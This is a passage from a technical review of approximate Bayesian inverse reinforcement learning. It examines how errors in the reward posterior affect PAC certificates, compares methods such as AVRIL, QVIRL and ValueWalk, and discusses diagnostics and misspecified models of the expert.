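A stronger condition preserves the usual performance without random choices. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2024) assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that two different divergences from the exact posterior stay bounded. The upper bound on regret then grows at the same rate as with exact inference, but with larger constants. Bounding only one of the divergences isn't enough, and neither is reported for the tests on the 100 boards.

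### When a narrow posterior certifies a policy too early

Some users need a guarantee that a policy is good enough. In their 2025 paper, Bajgar and colleagues use a criterion called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". A policy $\pi$ satisfies it for a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a risk limit $\delta$ if

$$P_{r|D}\big(\text{regret of }\pi\ge\epsilon\big)\le\delta.$$

This probability comes from the reward posterior. If the posterior is too narrow, the stopping criterion can be met before the agent has enough evidence, and a user who stops then ends up with an unreliable policy.

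The table covers a single decision where the alternative action's advantage has a Gaussian posterior and an approximation has the right mean but too small a standard deviation. It shows the true risk of a policy that barely passes the test.

| Stated risk limit | True risk if the posterior is 22% too narrow | True risk if it is 50% too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 26% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% |
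| 1% | 3.5% | 12% |

Errors in the spread cause the largest relative errors in estimated risk when the limit is strict, because strict limits depend on the far tail. In an extreme case, a plain ensemble with no spread, the ensemble's best policy is certified after the first demonstration. An approximation can also overstate the risk. After three choices of action 1 in the two-action example, action 2 has a 3% chance of being better under the exact posterior and a 7% chance under mean-field inference. With a 5% limit and almost no tolerance for regret, action 1 would be certified under the exact posterior but not under mean-field inference.

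On a whole board, even fewer samples may reveal the problem. Bajgar and colleagues prove that if a policy fails the criterion, there is at least one state where, with probability at least $\delta/|\mathcal{S}|$, its action is worse than the best one by $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ or more. Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. With $\delta=0.1$ and 64 squares, that minimum probability is 0.16%, or about eight in 5,000 samples. If the posterior of the gap between the two actions is Gaussian with a mean below that threshold, halving its standard deviation reduces a probability of 0.16% to about two in a billion, and 5,000 samples will almost certainly not show the problem.

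Their method for reaching the criterion, PAC-EIG, looks for these states. It sorts each alternative action into one of three groups: no better than the agent's action, better by less than $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$, or better by at least that much. It then requests the demonstration that should give the most information about this sorting. They prove that until the criterion holds, some request always has at least a minimum expected information gain, so the method can't run out of useful requests too early.

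The resulting bound on the number of questions is far too loose to use for planning. It is about nine trillion for 100 squares, five actions, $\beta=4$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$. In experiments on boards of that size with two possible starting squares, a variant that gives more weight to frequently visited squares reached the criterion within 50 questions.

The proof assumes exact Bayesian updating, so it doesn't cover AVRIL or QVIRL. Bajgar and colleagues used MCMC samples throughout these experiments. One could test whether QVIRL's certificates are reliable by using it to certify policies on many simulated boards and counting how often the true regret exceeds $\epsilon$. Its average coverage suggests that it wouldn't certify policies much too early, but its poor CVaR results are a reason to check.

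### Which errors affect which decisions

| Error in the posterior | Decisions it can change | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong mean rewards | All of them, including maximising expected return | The agent prefers the wrong route |
| Right means, all widths too small | Cautious choices, value-at-risk questions, certificates | Too much risk, too few questions, early certificates |
| Right means, all widths too large | The same decisions | Needless detours and late certificates |
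| Missing correlations | CVaR along a path, information gain, certificates | Too much or too little caution, depending on the sign of the correlation |
| Missing skew or a missing peak | CVaR, certificates with a strict limit | Rare but costly outcomes disappear |
| Width that doesn't respond to data | Choice of questions, when to stop asking | Repeated questions and stalled learning |
| No probability on an option that may be best | Thompson sampling and other exploration | The agent never collects the data that would correct it |

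## Do the findings hold for large problems and imperfect models of the expert?

Nobody knows how accurate the reward posteriors of AVRIL and QVIRL are on large problems, because there is no exact posterior to compare them with. Researchers measure how well the learned policy performs and how well it predicts the expert's actions. QVIRL mostly beats AVRIL on these measures when demonstrations are few. However, a method can do well on both measures even if its posterior is badly wrong.

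The exact posterior is also only as accurate as its model of the expert. When that model is wrong, an approximation that is wider than the exact posterior can, by luck, be closer to the truth.

### ValueWalk and AVRIL on three control tasks

In the ValueWalk paper, Bajgar and colleagues compared their method with AVRIL on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) and Lunar Lander. Each learner received between 1 and 15 demonstrations and no model of the environment. With 15 demonstrations, both methods came close to the expert's performance, and ValueWalk reached that level with fewer. Training took 2 to 19 hours for ValueWalk and 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

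On 100 held-out trajectories, ValueWalk's predictions improved as it received more demonstrations, and their entropy fell, meaning they became more definite. AVRIL's predictions improved consistently only on Lunar Lander, and their entropy tended to rise.

The rising entropy of AVRIL's predictions is a warning sign because, under exact Bayesian inference, more data lower the entropy of predictions on average, although a particular dataset can raise it. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that AVRIL overfits when it has few demonstrations, which makes its early predictions overconfident. However, these predictions come from AVRIL's single Q-network, so the result doesn't test its reward distribution.

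ValueWalk isn't an exact reference on continuous tasks like these. Its network for Lunar Lander has only about 900 weights, compared with about 5,000 in AVRIL's Q-network. ValueWalk also estimates the value of the next state from the single next state in the data, and Bajgar and colleagues don't report $\hat R$ for these tasks. If ValueWalk and AVRIL gave different reward posteriors on Lunar Lander, we couldn't tell which one was wrong.

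### QVIRL on driving and Atari games

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on Lunar Lander and on Highway, a simulated drive through traffic. QVIRL reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, behavioural cloning or IQ-Learn, and its results varied less between runs. All the other methods eventually matched the expert's return too, with 15 demonstrations on Lunar Lander and 3 on Highway. Similarly, QVIRL predicted held-out actions well after one demonstration, while the others overfitted at first.

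Each of these runs took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core. The Atari runs, which learn from raw pixels, took about 90 minutes on a graphics processor for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders. Each method received 20 demonstrations per game:

| | Pong: return, log-likelihood | Space Invaders: return, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1, −14.8 | 597, −18.7 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0, −12.4 | 740, −9.0 |
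| AVRIL | −5.2, −8.8 | 658, −18.6 |
| QVIRL | 19.7, −2.1 | 701, −5.2 |

QVIRL has by far the best log-likelihoods, but they aren't good. Both games have six actions, so assigning each a probability of 1/6 would score −1.8 per action. If the table shows averages per action, as the size of the numbers suggests, this uniform guess would beat every method in both games. A calibrated forecaster can't do worse than a uniform guess on average, so QVIRL's predictions were overconfident, unless its approximate softmax formula caused the low scores.

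The comparison also favours QVIRL because averaging over uncertain Q-values makes its predictions less extreme, which would help any overconfident method. Softening the other methods' predictions by a constant factor, chosen on separate data, would show how much of QVIRL's lead comes from less extreme predictions alone.

QVIRL's results on the 100 small boards may not carry over to these continuous tasks, because its loss now includes a constant $\lambda$ that the user has to choose. This constant multiplies the distance from the prior, which QVIRL computes on batches of sampled states. In an ordinary ELBO, multiplying the KL term by $w$ is equivalent to counting every demonstration $1/w$ times. A weight four times too small would therefore roughly halve the posterior's width in the directions that the demonstrations determine. Bajgar and colleagues write that QVIRL is robust to this weighting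 but report no test of it.

On Lunar Lander and Highway, training also adjusts the width and smoothness of the prior, so QVIRL does not approximate the posterior for a prior fixed in advance.

### Why return and prediction can't verify a posterior

A high return requires little more than ranking the actions correctly. In Pong, IQ-Learn had the highest return of the four methods, although it assigned a probability of about 0.0004% to a typical held-out action.

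Held-out likelihood is more demanding, but it can miss posteriors that are too narrow or too wide. In the two-action example, an approximation that gives the sum of the rewards a tenth of the correct variance has exactly the same held-out likelihood as the exact posterior, however many choices one tests. After a million choices, QVIRL's posterior for the difference between the rewards is still far too wide, yet it predicts the next choice correctly.

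The held-out actions also come from states that the expert visits. An agent needs its uncertainty estimates most in other states, where there are no expert actions to predict.

### The same problem in language models

Cai and colleagues (AAAI 2025) applied AVRIL's objective to language models. They added two outputs to a language model, one for Q-values and one for the mean and standard deviation of the reward. When they started from GPT-2, the learned reward scored the better of two answers higher in 72.4% of cases on a helpfulness dataset, compared with 69.4% for a standard reward model. The two were almost equal on a harmlessness dataset.

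Cai and colleagues also measured the reward model's score on a public benchmark and how often people or models would prefer the resulting answers. None of these tests checks the standard deviation, and the later fine-tuning uses only the expected reward. If the variance formula derived earlier applies here, the standard deviation depends mostly on $\lambda$ rather than on the amount of evidence.

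Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, pay more attention to uncertainty. They train language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward, then try to recover that reward by comparing the models' outputs before and after training. They model the reward as a weighted sum of fixed text features and fit a mean-field Gaussian posterior over the weights. The predicted preferences are well calibrated, and a model fine-tuned on the posterior mean reward becomes about as non-toxic as one trained on the true reward.

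Their evidence about the posterior's width is weaker. They show that the posterior narrows when they process the data in five rounds instead of one, with the log determinant of its covariance falling from −196 to −897. Because the model has 2,048 features, the average weight's standard deviation falls by only about 16%. A narrower posterior also isn't necessarily more accurate. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so if both versions used all the data, the difference is an approximation error.

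Bou and colleagues also find a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation probably follows from the formula for the variance. With independent weights, the variance is a weighted sum of squared features, and the features are scaled to have mean zero on the training data, so even the prior would give unusual texts a high variance.

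### Three checks that need no exact posterior

The first check is to run the coverage and calibration tests described earlier on simulated experts, each trained on a reward function drawn from the prior. The simulator's built-in reward isn't enough because it is only one function and wasn't drawn from the prior. Fitting QVIRL to 100 simulated experts on Lunar Lander would take 3 to 25 hours on one core, plus the time to train the experts.

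Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, propose a more lenient version that only checks whether the centre of the posterior is biased. They point out that a variational posterior often has a good centre even when its shape is poor. They also warn that simulated data can't show how a method behaves when the real data don't fit the model.

Their second proposal checks the whole posterior for one dataset:

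1. Draw several thousand samples from the approximation $q$.
2. For each sample, divide the prior density times the likelihood by the density of $q$.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails, to the largest ratios.
4. Report its shape parameter $\hat k$. Below 0.5, the approximation is close. Between 0.5 and 0.7 it is still useful, and above 0.7 it is unreliable.

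A very large ratio means that $q$ has almost no density somewhere the exact posterior has plenty. The unknown constant $p(D)$ multiplies all ratios equally, so it doesn't affect $\hat k$. By contrast, no particular ELBO value indicates a good fit, because the ELBO depends on $p(D)$.

For a Gaussian approximation with the right mean but only $w$ times the right standard deviation, the true shape parameter is

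$$k=1-w^2.$$

An approximation half as wide as it should be fails, with $k=0.75$, but one that is only 22% too narrow passes, with $k=0.39$. Small errors add up when there are many rewards. If 64 independent rewards were each 22% too narrow, the estimate of $k$ from a few thousand samples would probably exceed 0.7.

The check suits QVIRL on small boards because ValueWalk's formula gives the density of each sampled set of Q-values without planning. Applying the check to AVRIL would require planning for each sampled reward. Neither the AVRIL paper nor the QVIRL paper reports $\hat k$.

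The diagnostic can pass posteriors that are too wide. For example, if a method returned the prior, the ratios would equal the likelihood, which never exceeds 1, so the true $k$ couldn't be positive. A pass therefore mainly means that one can correct the samples by weighting them with their ratios. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) describes how to do this without letting a few huge ratios dominate.

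The 0.7 limit is still in use, for instance in *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* (2025). However, *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024) found $\hat k$ ineffective for judging its estimates of supernova distances. It also cites earlier findings that the diagnostic gets worse with more parameters and doesn't always track the quality of the approximation.

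The third check is to freeze most of the network and sample the last layer with MCMC, as Bayesian REX does for Atari. Bou and colleagues' problem is well suited to this because, with their fixed features, Gaussian prior and preference data, the posterior has a single peak and computing its density requires no planning. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo should therefore be able to sample the 2,048 weights. Comparing those samples with the mean-field fit would show how much narrower the fit is. The comparison would not measure uncertainty in the features, which may be larger.

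### QVIRL with the wrong rationality coefficient

None of these checks test the model of the expert, which was correct by design in the main QVIRL experiments. A real expert's $\beta$ is unknown, and the expert may not follow the Boltzmann model at all.

Bajgar and colleagues tested the milder problem, a wrong $\beta$. They chose four values of $\beta$ that produce behaviour from random to optimal on gridworlds, and trained QVIRL with every combination of true and assumed value. They repeated this over 30 seeds with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and compared the probabilities that the expert and QVIRL gave to the optimal action.

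With little data, QVIRL did best when it assumed a less rational expert (a lower $\beta$) than the true one. With more data, the mismatch between the assumed and true $\beta$ explained more of the results. Overall, slightly underestimating $\beta$ seemed safer than overestimating it.

A likely reason is that a high $\beta$ makes small mistakes look like strong evidence. Suppose an expert picks an action that is worse by 0.5. The model gives this choice a probability of 27% when $\beta=2$ but only 0.7% when $\beta=10$, so at the higher $\beta$ the learner will change its estimate of the rewards to explain the choice. With only one demonstration, there is no other data to correct that change.

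The experiment measures predictions, not the reward posterior. Bajgar and colleagues also didn't run ValueWalk with the wrong values, so it is unclear whether a low $\beta$ would also benefit the exact posterior or whether it offsets one of QVIRL's errors.

### How much harm does a wrong model do?

With unlimited data, a wrong $\beta$ is one of the least harmful mistakes. Q-values scale with the reward, so an expert with half the assumed $\beta$ behaves exactly like one with the assumed $\beta$ and half the reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that rescaling the reward this way never changes which of two policies is better. For a closely related model of the expert, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the expert's loss of return grows at most with the square of the mismatch, so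 the bound is 25 times lower for a 10% mismatch than for a 50% mismatch.

Other mistakes change the ranking of policies. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who plans only a few steps ahead and so walks to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one. In the paper's experiments, using the wrong model did far more harm than the irrationality did. The irrationality sometimes helped a learner that modeled it correctly.

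*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies a learner that is wrong about which options the person had. A shopper who can't judge a plainly packaged product may buy the flashy one, and the learner infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the learner moves towards the opposite of the true reward. People also improve with practice, but earlier models of human feedback assume a fixed policy, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes. A learner with such a model treats a beginner's early mistakes as evidence of what the beginner wants.

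*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a nearly correct model of the expert can still lead to a very wrong reward. For any dataset with continuous actions, the paper constructs a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction is artificial, since the person deviates from the model only at the actions in the dataset.

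They also prove a reassuring result. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the ones inferred with the wrong model $\tilde\pi$. If the log probability of every action curves downwards in $\theta$ at a rate of at least $c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\Vert\tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the person's actual policy. The error in the reward is then at most proportional to the error in the model.

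The constant can be large, however. In the two-action example with $\beta=2$, the curvature is $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of action 1. If the reward difference is at most 1, then $2/c$ is about 5. If it can be as large as 3, the expert can be almost deterministic and $2/c$ is about 200. The proof also assumes that the data determine the reward uniquely, which excludes the ambiguity that keeps reward posteriors wide.

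Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimate the chance of slipping, care too much about the near future, or are still learning. They also collected Lunar Lander demonstrations from 10 people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity. In all cases, the inferred reward improved as the model of the person got closer to their actual behaviour. But the algorithm had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad.

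*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' positive result, which depends on a curvature condition and averages over datasets, because Skalse and Abate examine what a model guarantees for every possible reward function.

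Better models of the expert help but won't remove the problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be fully correct. It also reviews attempts to learn the model from data, which have run into practical difficulties and impossibility theorems.

Most of this work concerns single reward estimates, but it still matters for posteriors. As data accumulate, the exact posterior becomes very narrow around the same wrong estimate, provided the data determine the reward.

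### Can a wider approximation beat the exact posterior?

Suppose the true difference between the two rewards is 1 and the true $\beta$ is 2, so the expert picks action 1 in 88% of a million choices. The learner may assume a different $\beta$. For each assumed $\beta$, the table compares the exact posterior of the difference with the posterior from QVIRL's objective, using the same prior as before.

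| Assumed $\beta$ | Exact posterior: mean, standard deviation | QVIRL's objective: mean, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00, 0.00 | 2.26, 0.95 |
| 2 (correct) | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.45, 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50, 0.00 | 1.16, 0.95 |

With either wrong value of $\beta$, the exact posterior practically rules out the true reward, while QVIRL's 90% interval contains it. At $\beta=4$, QVIRL's mean is also closer to it. If action 1 carried an extra penalty of 0.7, an agent that maximises expected reward would wrongly reject it under the exact posterior but correctly take it under QVIRL's. Lai and colleagues had this kind of benefit in mind when they defended objectives aimed at prediction.

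But QVIRL's standard deviation is 0.95 in every row, including the one where the model is correct. It comes from the prior and the objective, not from the mistake in $\beta$. With the correct $\beta$ and an extra cost of 1.2, the exact posterior leads to the right choice and QVIRL's to the wrong one. With a narrower prior, QVIRL's interval would shrink and could miss the true value too. An approximation that is too narrow, such as a collapsed AVRIL posterior, offers no protection against a wrong $\beta$.

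The model should include any uncertainty about the expert so that exact inference can account for it. Suppose the learner considers $\beta$ values of 1, 2 and 4 equally likely. The million choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and the difference, so the exact posterior puts about 37% on a difference of 2, 39% on the true value of 1, and 24% on 0.5. The posterior stays wide because the data can't distinguish a reliable expert with weak preferences from an unreliable one with strong preferences. Bajgar and colleagues suggest, as future work, inferring $\beta$ along with the Q-values.

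The errors from the approximation and from the model of the expert therefore need separate measurements. On a small board, this takes four runs: ValueWalk and the approximate method, each with a correct and a wrong model of the expert. The difference between the two methods under the same model is the approximation error, and the difference between the two ValueWalk runs is the effect of the wrong model. A single comparison with the true reward mixes the two errors, and a method can do well on it because they cancel.
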